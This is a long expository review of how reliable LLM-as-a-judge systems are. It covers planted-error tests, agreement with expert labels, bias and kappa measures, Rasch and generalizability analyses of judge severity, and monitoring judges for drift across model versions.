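Rubric criteria that name specific facts help judges notice planted errors. In a separate test by Farrow and colleagues, removing such criteria raised the share of pairs with difficult errors that were scored as ties from 3.6% to 39%. But the writer of a rubric can't anticipate every error, such as a wrong dose. The researchers also tried checking each claim against web searches, using 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally. This caught the planted error in about 78% of pairs, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had checked whether those originals contained errors, so some of the flags may have been correct.

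A judge may approve a mathematical solution because its final answer is right, without checking the steps. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes a test that damages the reasoning but keeps the correct final answer, so a judge that rejects the altered solution must be reacting to the reasoning.

Even fairly strong judges have difficulty with conceptual errors. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, four judges labelled at most about a third of the planted conceptual defects as errors. They raised no false alarms on the same steps without the defects. The benchmark's chosen judge, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, caught about as many planted defects as GPT-5.

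### Noticing an error and lowering the score

A judge may notice an error and still pass the answer. Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts in which a judge had rated a faulty run safe. In nine of them, the judge had written in its explanation that the reported value contradicted the patient's record.

Judges can also notice a flaw in code without treating it as one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that gave 4 out of 5 to code that destroyed information about errors, praising this as "defensive". The judge had already found the relevant code, so telling it to read more carefully wouldn't have helped. It needed a rule stating that hiding errors is a fault.

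Even when the judge counts something as a fault, the scoring formula may cancel the effect. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, studied a system that answers questions by querying a database and combines a judge's findings with other checks to decide whether to show each answer. The judge raised a problem in 58 answers with a planted error in a total or similar calculation, but the system still passed 11 of them.

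A judge can also fail a faulty answer for an unrelated reason. Shah and colleagues measured this with answers that cited outdated technical standards. When any complaint counted as a catch, Qwen2.5 14B caught 62% of the faults and Gemma caught 76%. When the judge also had to give the right reason, the figures fell to 33% and 24%, putting Qwen ahead. The stricter figures are uncertain, because a human checker agreed with the automatic scoring of reasons on only 35 of 50 replies.

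A test should record both whether the verdict changes and whether the judge's explanation identifies the planted error. If the judge never mentions the error, it may need more information or may need to be replaced with a better model. If it mentions the error but still passes the answer, the rubric or the scoring rule is more likely to be the problem.

### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

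How researchers create and select errors affects how hard the errors are to find. At first, Chen and colleagues kept an edit only if a checking model confirmed that it made the claim broader. The model rejected all 12 strengthened claims that had passed the other checks, each time detecting the change but classifying it as unimportant. Keeping this rule would have left only errors that a model could already recognise, and every judge's R would probably have looked better. Farrow and colleagues' pipeline carries a similar risk, because a model had to confirm each planted error. However, that model was told which error to look for, so its task was easier than a judge's.

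In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) distinguish errors that models make naturally, errors that researchers provoke and errors that they construct. They warn against comparing scores across benchmarks that use different kinds of error. A constructed error can look natural and still be unrepresentative. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 83.7% of the model-written programs for students' work. But about two thirds of the model-written bugs involved faulty conditions or boundaries, while 28.3% of the students' programs had errors that fitted none of the named categories.

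Such differences can affect judges' accuracy. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), judges graded 224 solutions by real students and 224 by language models imitating students, all for the same 14 problems. Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert score on 67.6% of the models' solutions but only 37.7% of the students'. GPT-5.2 matched it on 51.6% and 33.9%, respectively. The errors in the models' solutions were not planted, so the study shows only that accuracy on one source of errors may not carry over to another.

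Venkat and Anjali compared planted and natural errors more directly. Their system withheld 70% to 90% of the planted errors using judge-based checks, but only 43.7% of the answers that were wrong to begin with using its overall score. It also withheld 35.7% of the correct answers, so the score barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The planted errors were probably easier to catch because each one matched a failure that the checks were designed to detect.

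Planted errors can be realistic when a task has few ways to go wrong. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) compared planted multiplication errors with a model's own errors. Nearly all of the model's own errors appeared at least once among about 100,000 planted ones. Researchers can make the same comparison for other tasks if they collect a sample of natural errors, though the errors in open-ended advice will be harder to cover than those in multiplication.

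Even with realistic errors, test results don't match everyday use, because faulty answers are usually far more common in the test. Ghafouri's test set had 416 faulty runs and 193 correct ones. The strongest judge's warnings would be right 63% of the time if 5% of an agent's runs were faulty, but only a quarter of the time if 1% were.

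## Checking judges against expert labels

Expert labels let researchers test a judge on the errors that models make in ordinary answers. Experts and the judge grade the same set of answers. If the experts are right, every disagreement is either an error the judge missed or a false alarm. Counting the two separately shows how often the judge is wrong and whether it is too lenient or too strict.

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues made an early estimate of this kind in *Judging the Judges* (2024), using models that graded short answers to trivia questions. They assumed that a judge gives the right verdict with some fixed probability and otherwise guesses, then calculated what share of the guesses were passes. For most judges, the share was well over half. Those judges therefore tended to be lenient when they were wrong, though newer judges don't all err in the same direction.

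### The same number of errors, in different directions

For *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) needed a judge to grade responses to 413 questions about US law. Practising attorneys wrote the questions and a rubric for each, with an average of 9.4 yes-or-no items. A response counts as correct only if it passes every item and its cited sources check out. To compare three candidate judges, the researchers took 45 responses to 15 of the questions and had three attorneys grade them on 341 rubric items in total. They treated the attorneys' majority verdict as correct.

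The researchers treat a pass as the positive class, so their "false positives" are misses and their "false negatives" are false alarms. They report both as shares of all 341 items. The table gives these shares as counts, along with the rates and d′ values calculated from them.

| | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses ("false positives") | 19 (5.6%) | 10 (2.9%) | 11 (3.2%) |
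| False alarms ("false negatives") | 24 (7.0%) | 33 (9.7%) | 35 (10.3%) |
| All errors | 43 | 43 | 46 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.715 | 0.726 | 0.708 |
| Items passed (attorneys: 67.7%) | 66.3% | 61.0% | 60.7% |
| Error sensitivity | 83% | 91% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 14% | 15% |
| d′ | 2.20 | 2.40 | 2.31 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini made 43 errors each. Gemini has the higher kappa only because it passed fewer items, which lowers the agreement expected by chance from 0.56 to 0.54. Drozdov and colleagues still chose GPT-5.4. It made 1.3 false alarms for every miss, while the two stricter judges made more than three, and its pass rate was closest to the attorneys'.

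That choice makes sense for a benchmark meant to report what share of answers a lawyer would accept. A law firm that wanted to catch bad advice might prefer Gemini, which missed about half as many faulty items. Gemini also has the higher balanced accuracy (88% against 86%), the measure that Collot and colleagues recommend for comparing models' fault rates. But the test had only 110 faulty items, so the gaps in d′ and balanced accuracy could easily be due to chance.

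A judge that makes equal numbers of misses and false alarms on single items will usually be too strict on whole responses. One false alarm is enough to fail a correct response, but a faulty response passes only if the judge misses every faulty item and raises no false alarms on the others. Drozdov and colleagues accept that their published scores are probably a little low for this kind of reason. GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys on 86.7% of whole responses.

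Their argument against favouritism is weaker. They conclude that no judge was lenient towards its own developer's models, because each judge agreed with the attorneys least on those models. But low agreement doesn't show whether a judge was too strict or too lenient. A judge that overlooked errors by its own developer's models would also disagree with the attorneys more often on them. Separate counts of misses and false alarms for each model family would settle the question, which matters because GPT-5.5 is second on this benchmark, only 2.9 points behind Claude Opus 4.8.

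### Do the judges outperform a lawyer?

All three judges agreed with the majority of three attorneys more often than the human baseline of 83.4%, but this does not show that they graded better than a lawyer. Drozdov and colleagues describe the baseline in two ways; in their table of results, it is the agreement between one attorney and another. The comparison is therefore uneven, because a majority of three is steadier than a single attorney's label.

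The attorneys' pairwise disagreement rate can be converted into a rate of agreement with the majority. On a pass-or-fail item, three attorneys either agree or split two to one, and in a split, two of the three pairs disagree. If pairs disagree on 16.6% of items, the attorneys must have split on about 25% of items (16.6% × 3/2). Each attorney is in the minority on a third of those items on average, and so agrees with the majority on about 92% of all items. The judges all scored lower, at 86.5% to 87.4%.

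This second comparison favours the attorneys because each one's vote helps form the majority. The fairest test would be how often the judge agrees with a single attorney. Based on the published figures, GPT-5.4's rate is somewhere between 79% and 87.5%, depending on whether its errors fell on items where the attorneys were unanimous or split. The 83.4% baseline is in the middle of that range, so the study doesn't show whether the judge or a typical attorney is the better grader.

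### Small bias, large distance

When a judge gives scores instead of passes and fails, the direction and the size of its errors need separate measures:

average bias = mean of (judge's score − expert's score)

average distance = mean of |judge's score − expert's score|

A judge that scores one answer 13 points too high and the next 13 points too low has an average bias of 0 and an average distance of 13.

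*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) reports both. Native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic wrote 103 questions and graded 302 responses from three models. Five judges then applied the same rubrics, but none graded responses from its own developer's models. The rubrics add points for required content and subtract points for particular errors, so a score can be negative. One model, asked what Iraqis call two of their banknotes, missed both names and mostly gave terms for other sums of money. It scored −26 out of a possible 37 points, or −70%.

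| Judge | Average bias | Average distance | Too high by | Too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1.12 | 10.21 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | +3.32 | 10.61 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +6.10 | 11.35 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | +6.56 | 12.42 | 9.5 | 2.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | +2.01 | 13.03 | 7.5 | 5.5 |

All figures are percentage points. The last two columns are calculated from the other two and split the distance into the part above the expert's score and the part below it, each averaged over all responses. Grok has the largest distance but the second-smallest bias, because its errors go both ways and largely cancel out. Claude's errors are mostly scores that are too high. Subtracting 6 points from every Claude score would remove its average leniency, but subtracting 2 points from every Grok score would leave most of its errors.

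Abdoli and colleagues' result for Grok contradicts their claim that leniency and distance measure the same failure on a rubric with many penalties.

The design also makes judges look lenient. The experts wrote penalty items only for errors they had found in the response, so a judge that disagrees about a penalty can only cancel it, which raises the score. The judge has no item for reporting an error that the expert overlooked. Four of the five judges came out lenient, and the rubric probably explains some of that leniency. GPT-5.4's scores were slightly lower than the experts', even though its disagreements over penalties could only have raised them, so it must have been stricter than the experts about required content.

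### What raw agreement leaves out

Many developers check a judge by reporting how often its verdicts match human ones. Norman and colleagues compared this raw agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, for 21 judges. On MT-Bench, raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85%, but kappa was only 0.376 to 0.511. Each judge's raw agreement was 33.8 to 41.3 points higher than its kappa on a 100-point scale.

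They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which explains only about half of it. They put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, since a verdict can be A, B or a tie. At that rate, Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 84.9% would give a kappa of

(0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77,

yet its reported kappa is 0.511. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. Norman and colleagues drop every comparison that the human called a tie when they calculate raw agreement, but they seem to keep those comparisons for kappa. A kappa of 0.511 would then correspond to agreement on about 67% of all comparisons. Leaving out the ties would account for roughly 17 of the 34 points, and chance for the other 16 or so.

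The low kappas are therefore less worrying than they look. When people clearly prefer one answer, these judges usually agree with them, but the judges often disagree with people about whether two answers are equally good. This is a serious problem if a judge has to recognise ties, but a minor one if it only has to find clear winners.

A judge's strong agreement with one set of labels is also weak evidence that it will agree with another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but only the twentieth-highest on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is correct. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had the two highest kappas on both.

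### Is a stronger model a better judge?

Norman and colleagues' results suggest that it depends on what the labels record. Here are three generations of OpenAI models:

| Cohen's kappa | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (correct answers) | 0.309 | 0.487 | 0.606 |
| MT-Bench (human preferences) | 0.451 | 0.451 | 0.457 |

A more capable model can solve more problems itself, which helps it judge answers to questions that have a right answer. Capability seems to help much less in predicting which of two decent answers a person preferred. Disagreement among the people who labeled MT-Bench may also limit how high any judge can score on it. GPT-5.4 might do better in normal use, because the researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning to keep the judges comparable.

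Research proposals are a harder case because judging their promise is largely a matter of professional taste. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had ten AI safety researchers score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They picked 92 pairs in which a researcher had, with strong confidence, scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal in an estimated 77% of pairs. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose it in 60%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general benchmarks, did about as well as chance.

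Even the 60% is uncertain. With 92 pairs, each model's accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 points, and if 19 models guessed independently, we would expect the best score to be about 60%. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Baig and colleagues found that its accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest setting. In a second version of the test, where it scored one proposal at a time, its accuracy rose from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both versions.

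Part of the failure comes from the set-up, in which each proposal responded to a question. The rubric told both the human graders and the models not to focus on how well the proposal answered that question, but the models often focused on the question anyway. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the overall 60%, the model agreed on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, well below chance. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points, or about three pairs.

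Newer models still did poorly when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026. Her report, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. The test has so few pairs that small differences between models, or between a model and chance, mean little.

The same kind of model does far better when one proposal has a definite flaw. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) reconstructed experiment proposals from published machine-learning papers and planted a methodological flaw in a copy of each. Claude Opus 5 picked the sound version in both presentation orders for 77.9% of 1,858 pairs, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. But it was near chance on *TASTE*, a weakness that a planted-error test would have missed. Evidently, being able to find a concrete mistake doesn't give it the researchers' sense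 of which project is worth doing.

### When the experts disagree

All of these comparisons treat the expert's label as the truth, but it is sometimes clearly wrong. Before the researchers in *TASTE* discussed the proposals, their preferences matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Each researcher then discussed the disagreements with a partner and revised the scores, but this alone didn't improve agreement with researchers other than the partner, which was 49% afterwards. Only the preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion had clearly higher agreement, at 68%. Choosing pairs of proposals with a wide gap in scores raised agreement further.

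Such filtering gives cleaner labels, but the benchmark then tests judges only on clear cases. A judge that does well on those may still do badly on the doubtful cases, which a team might most want help with.

Experts can also differ in severity, as judges do. In the Arabic study, a single expert graded each response, and the Egyptian experts were more lenient than the Iraqi ones. The Iraqi experts recorded cultural misattributions, such as attributing a word or custom to the wrong community, about 117 times as often per response as the Egyptians did. For invented facts, which leave less room for opinion, the ratio was only 1.7. The models being graded may know Egyptian Arabic better, but Abdoli and colleagues think a difference in severity explains much of the gap. A judge with one fixed standard would then look lenient compared with an Iraqi expert and strict compared with an Egyptian one.

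Even random mistakes by experts can give a misleading picture of a judge. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are sound and 200 are faulty, the expert mislabels 5% of each group, and the judge is always right.

| | Expert labels it faulty | Expert labels it sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge fails it** | 190 | 10 (apparent false alarms) |
| **Judge passes it** | 40 (apparent misses) | 760 |

The perfect judge appears to make four misses for every false alarm and to have an error sensitivity of 83% (190/230). It looks lenient only because sound answers outnumber faulty ones, so more of them receive a wrong label. If most answers were faulty, the same judge would look too strict.

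In the legal results, the attorneys passed about two thirds of the items, so random labelling mistakes would have added about twice as many apparent misses as false alarms. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 erred toward false alarms instead, so such mistakes can't explain why they looked strict, and they did apply a stricter standard than the attorneys.

Having a second expert score even a sample of the answers would show how much experts disagree with each other, which is a baseline for the disagreement between judge and expert. The Arabic study has no second expert's scores, so we can't tell whether GPT-5.4's average distance of 10 points from the expert is more or less than the distance between two native speakers.

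### Strictness by study

The table shows how far each judge's pass rate or average score was from a reference, in percentage points. A minus sign means the judge was stricter than the reference. The first two rows use experts as the reference. The other rows come from studies that compared judges only with one another, so the reference is the average of the judges tested.

| Study | Reference | GPT | Gemini | Claude |
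|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drozdov and colleagues, legal research | majority of three attorneys | 5.4: −1.4 | 3.1 Pro: −6.7 | Sonnet 4.6: −7.0 |
| Abdoli and colleagues, Arabic culture and language | one expert | 5.4: −1.1 | 3.1 Pro: +3.3 | Opus 4.7: +6.1 |
| *MCP-Atlas*, facts found with tools | three judges | 5.4: −1.6 | 3.1 Pro: +1.5 | Opus 4.6: 0.0 |
| *COMPLEXIF*, following instructions | three judges | 5.5: −3.3 | not tested | Opus 4.6: +3.6 |
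| *Science Edge Evaluation*, matching a final answer | two judges | 5.5: 0.0 | 3.1 Pro: 0.0 | not tested |
| *aipsy-judge*, handling of a crisis | three judges | 5.4 mini: −4.3 | 2.5 Flash: +12.7 | Sonnet 4.6: −8.4 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was strict on legal work, lenient on the Arabic rubric and the most generous of the three judges in *MCP-Atlas*. A team that chose it because it was strict with lawyers' rubrics could find it lenient on another task. A judge's developer is not a reliable guide to its strictness either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was strict in both of its rows, while the Claude Opus models were lenient in two and average in one.

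In the two studies with expert labels, GPT-5.4 had the smallest average bias of all the judges, at just over a point. The GPT judges were never more lenient than the reference, but this does not necessarily mean they were too strict.

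## Treating judges as human examiners are treated

Usually only one or two examiners read each exam essay, so a low mark can mean a weak essay or a strict examiner. Psychometrics, the study of measurement in testing, has methods for telling the two apart, and researchers now apply them to language-model judges.

### The many-facet Rasch model

One of the most widely used methods, according to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989. It describes how a rater chooses between two neighbouring scores, k − 1 and k:

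log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − α − δ − τ_k

P_k is the probability that the rater gives score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the score just below it. Their ratio is the odds of the higher score. Four terms determine those odds:

- θ is the quality of the essay.
- α is the severity of the rater.
- δ is the difficulty of the criterion. Raters may give high marks for spelling more freely than for argument.
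- τ_k is the difficulty of the step from k − 1 to k. Going from 4 to 5 may take more than going from 3 to 4.

All four terms are measured in logits. When the right-hand side is 0, the two scores are equally likely, and each extra logit multiplies the odds of the higher score by about 2.7. If θ is 1, δ is 0 and τ_k is 0.5, a rater with a severity of 0.5 is equally likely to give either score. For a rater with a severity of 1.5, the odds fall to 0.37, so it gives the higher of the two scores 27% of the time.

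Because the model estimates quality and severity together, it can compare examiners who read different essays, as long as other examiners also read enough of those essays. The basic version assumes that a rater is equally severe on everything it grades, which is often unrealistic.

### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli used this model and related tools to audit 12 judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. The judges graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Essays receive 0 to 200 points for each of five skills, in steps of 40, for a total of up to 1,000. Eleven of the judges also graded 1,400 English essays from the public ASAP collection, which includes two trained human raters' scores for each essay. Every judge scored every essay at least three times, at temperature 0.7.

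Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the data. This makes it harder to pick an analysis afterwards for its favourable results.

The table shows the results for the Portuguese essays, in points out of 1,000. "Typical error" is the root-mean-square difference from the human score. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the error that would remain after subtracting each judge's average difference from its scores.

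| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human score | Typical error | Error left after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 | 181 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 | 163 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 165 | 160 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 | 166 | 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 | 161 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | 167 | 155 |
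| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | 186 | 156 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | 204 | 160 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | 210 | 159 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 | 158 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 216 | 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 | 153 |

The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3, and the most severe, Sonnet 4.6, are 219 points apart, more than a full step on each of the five skills. The gap is 2.72 logits in the Rasch model, so for the same essay and skill, the odds of getting the higher of two neighbouring scores rather than the lower are about 15 times greater with Llama 3.3.

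The correlations with human scores, by contrast, are all between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation ignores severity because it uses only each score's distance from its rater's average. If three essays have human scores of 400, 600 and 800 and a judge gives them 211, 411 and 611, the correlation is 1, although every score is 189 points too low.

Sonnet 4.6 has the largest error before correction and the smallest after it, while Llama 3.3 has the largest after it. Even after correction, no judge's error is small. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human score would produce a typical error of about 180, and Llama 3.3 does no better than that. Its scores contain information about quality, but they vary too much given how weakly they correlate with the human scores.

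Trained human raters differ much less in severity than language-model judges do. On the English essays, the two human raters' average scores differed by about 1% of the score range or less, while those of the most lenient and most severe judges differed by 15% to 33%. Part of that contrast arises because the extremes of 11 judges are being compared with only two people. Comparing standard deviations is fairer, and by that measure the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'.

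A judge's severity in one language poorly predicted its severity in the other. All 11 judges were stricter than the human raters on all four English tasks, with Haiku 4.5 the strictest on average and Sonnet 4.6 in the middle. Llama 3.3, the only lenient judge in Portuguese, was slightly stricter than Sonnet 4.6 in English. Sunkavalli's rank correlations imply that rewording the rubric also reversed the order of severity for about 12 of the 55 pairs of judges in English, but for only about 3 in Portuguese.

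Severity can also depend on the quality of the essay. On the Portuguese essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human score on average and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Some of this is an artefact, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that a person happened to underrate, and even a fair judge would look lenient on those. To avoid this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one rater's scores and compared the judges with the other rater. The judges were still more lenient on weak essays than on strong ones on two of the four tasks, but not on the third, and the pattern reversed on the fourth.

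### Where differences in scores come from

Generalizability theory, another method from educational testing, divides the variation in a set of scores among its sources. For the Portuguese essays, Sunkavalli found these variance components:

| Source | What varies | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | Quality of essays on the same topic | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Topic | Average score from one topic to another | 836 | 3.5% |
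| Judge | Severity | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge and essay | A judge's opinion of one essay, beyond its general severity | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Judge and topic | A judge's severity from one topic to another | 245 | 1.0% |
| Repetition | The same judge's scores for the same essay | 1,877 | 7.8% |

The square roots of the variances give typical differences of about 64 points for severity, 59 for a judge's rating of a particular essay and 43 for repeated runs.

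The components also predict how much repeated scoring helps. If a judge scores each essay k times and a team averages the results, the dependability of the average is

φ(k) = V_essay / (V_essay + V_repetition / k)

where V stands for variance. A value of 1 means that the judge would give exactly the same average again. Nine of the 12 judges reached 0.80 with one run and the other three with two.

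This φ counts only random variation between runs as error. If a team wants to know whether a *different* judge would have given similar scores, differences between judges count as error too. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives formulas for two cases. Differences in judges' severity count fully as error when the score itself matters, but not when only the ranking of the essays matters. The figures below apply this approach to the audit's variances, treating topic as part of the essay.

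| Three ways to score an essay | Same judge or judges again | Different judges, ranking | Different judges, exact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, one run | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| One judge, three runs | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Three judges, one run each | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Running three judges once each raises the dependability of the exact score from 0.60 to 0.82, while running one judge three times raises it only to 0.63. The two options use the same number of calls and look equally dependable in the first column.

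Even the best figure in such a table does not detect errors that all judges share. Kishore shows this with simulated data in which every judge favours long answers. Averaged over three models and four prompts, the scores reach a reliability of 0.93 and correlate at 0.88 with the average human score. Kishore detects the preference for length only by checking whether the gap between judge and human scores grows with the length of the answer.

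### Predictions that failed

Sunkavalli expected that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people, as measured by weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Sunkavalli estimated severity from half of the essays and used the estimates to correct scores on the other half. After the correction, 16 pairs of judges swapped places in the ranking. But the largest swap involved a difference of only 0.029, and the test could rule out chance only for differences above 0.107, so it could have missed smaller real effects.

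Another prediction was that judges would be as accurate as a second trained rater. On the English essays, the best judge's error was smaller than the gap between the two human raters on one of the four tasks (2.63 points against 2.74). It was larger on the other three, and nearly twice as large on one of them (3.54 against 1.88).

### A halo result that reversed

Sunkavalli measured halo using residuals, the differences between the scores a judge gave and the scores the Rasch model predicted. If a judge that scores an essay's grammar higher than predicted also tends to score that essay's argument higher than predicted, the judge's residuals for the two skills are correlated.

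The pre-registered prediction was that judges would show more halo than trained human raters, by more than 0.10. The average correlation was 0.264 for the judges and 0.148 for the human raters, a difference of 0.116, so the prediction held narrowly. However, the judges' figure came from Portuguese essays and the human raters' from English ones, with different rubrics.

Sunkavalli then had 11 judges score the same English essays on the same criteria as the human raters, and analysed the judges and raters together. The result reversed, and the median judge had a smaller halo than either human rater on both tasks. Its halo was 0.19 on one task, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the humans, and 0.37 on the other, against 0.53 and 0.59.

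This check doesn't settle the matter either, and Sunkavalli considers the question open. The same human raters had halo values between 0.00 and 0.26 when analysed on their own, but between 0.36 and 0.59 with the judges included. A likely reason is that the 11 judges largely determine the joint estimate of each essay's quality. When a person's overall opinion of an essay differs from the judges', all of that person's residuals shift in the same direction, which looks like halo. The joint analysis may therefore overstate human halo, and the separate one may understate it.

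The evidence on reducing halo is better. When six of the cheaper judges scored each skill in a separate call, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also judges each criterion separately by default and traces the advice to do so to research on human raters that began in 1920.

### When a new version replaces the judge

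Five pairs of judges in the audit were successive models from the same provider, so Sunkavalli could measure how much an upgrade would change the scores of the same 977 essays.

| Change of version | Change in average score | Change in correlation | Change in weighted kappa (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.00 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | +0.02 | −0.13 to −0.09 |
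| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | +0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.03 | +0.12 to +0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | +0.03 | −0.01 to +0.03 |

All five changes in severity were larger than chance would explain. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good year groups would see a false decline of 133 points.

Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which severity changes while agreement with people stays the same. That prediction failed, because weighted kappa changed in four of the five cases. Kappa falls when a judge's scores move away from the human ones, even if the judge ranks the essays as well as before. But a team that watched only the correlation would have seen almost no sign of the drift, because the correlation never changed by more than 0.03.

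These comparisons were made through Amazon's cloud service, so some of the change could come from how Amazon runs each model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* removes most of that uncertainty by using fixed copies of open-weight models. Zhang and Yang had old and new versions score machine learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a specially built test set, but the difference was much smaller on ordinary proposals and could be due to chance. Newer judges are therefore not always stricter. In the essay audit, too, two upgrades made scores clearly more lenient.

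Mistral Small 3.2 had a more serious problem, giving 93% of 300 proposals the same score even though its written comments were specific to each proposal. When asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones, so the problem lay in turning its findings into a score. The problem also depended on the task, since the model still separated good from bad in code reviews.

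Mistral's average score also rose, and a team that looked only at the average could mistake the change for leniency. Subtracting a constant wouldn't make the scores informative, because they would still be nearly identical. Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 calls on a test set before adopting a new version. The team should first check whether the scores still vary, then whether the ranking has changed more than it does between runs of the same version, and last whether the average has changed.

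### Correcting and monitoring a judge with anchor essays

An anchor set of essays with human scores lets a team measure a judge's severity and correct for it. Sunkavalli tested several corrections on essays not used to calculate them. The simplest shifts all the judge's scores by the same amount so that their average matches the human average. Linear equating also stretches or shrinks the judge's scale, and equipercentile equating replaces each of the judge's scores with the human score of the same rank.

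| Correction with 100 anchor essays | Typical error, average of all judges | Nova Lite: wrongly failed | Nova Lite: wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Subtract the average difference | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear equating | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile equating | 178 | 14% | 14% |

The last two columns show shares of all essays at a pass mark of 600. Without correction, 56% of essays passed by the human score but failed by Nova Lite's. Subtracting the judge's average difference cut this to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%. The correction removed far more errors than it added, but the judge still got 26% of the essays wrong.

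A small anchor set is enough to get most of the benefit. Subtracting the average difference reduced the typical error to 167 points with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. More essays would help little, because the remaining error is mostly disagreement about particular essays. The more flexible equipercentile method did worse, probably because 100 essays are too few to estimate such a detailed correction.

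Anchor essays can also show whether a judge has changed. Sunkavalli simulated a monitor that scores the same 20 essays with the old and new versions and tests whether the average difference is zero. It had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts in the table, but detecting the 19-point change in Opus took about 100 essays. In every pair, the per-essay difference between the two versions' scores had a standard deviation of at least 47 points. The average over 20 essays therefore has a standard error of at least 10 points, which makes a 19-point change hard to distinguish from chance.

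Repeating such a test makes false alarms more likely. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 12 independent monthly checks would give at least one in 46% of years. The common practice of rerunning the test whenever a new score arrives is much worse. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), it raised a false alarm in 75% of data streams where nothing had changed.

Li proposes a test in which the judge rescores a fixed set of anchor answers alongside a product's new answers. Changes in the product can't affect the anchor scores, so any change in those scores must come from the judge. The test keeps the total risk of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often the team checks the results. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the test correctly attributed the change in scores to the judge in all 60 runs.

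### How far the essay results reach

The audit's human scores are its weakest part. The Portuguese scores came from websites that correct practice essays. Each essay had only one set of scores, and there was no information about who gave them. The 219-point spread between judges doesn't depend on these scores, but claims that a judge is too severe do. Weak human scores also lower the judges' correlations with them. On the English essays, which trained raters scored, the best judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.69.

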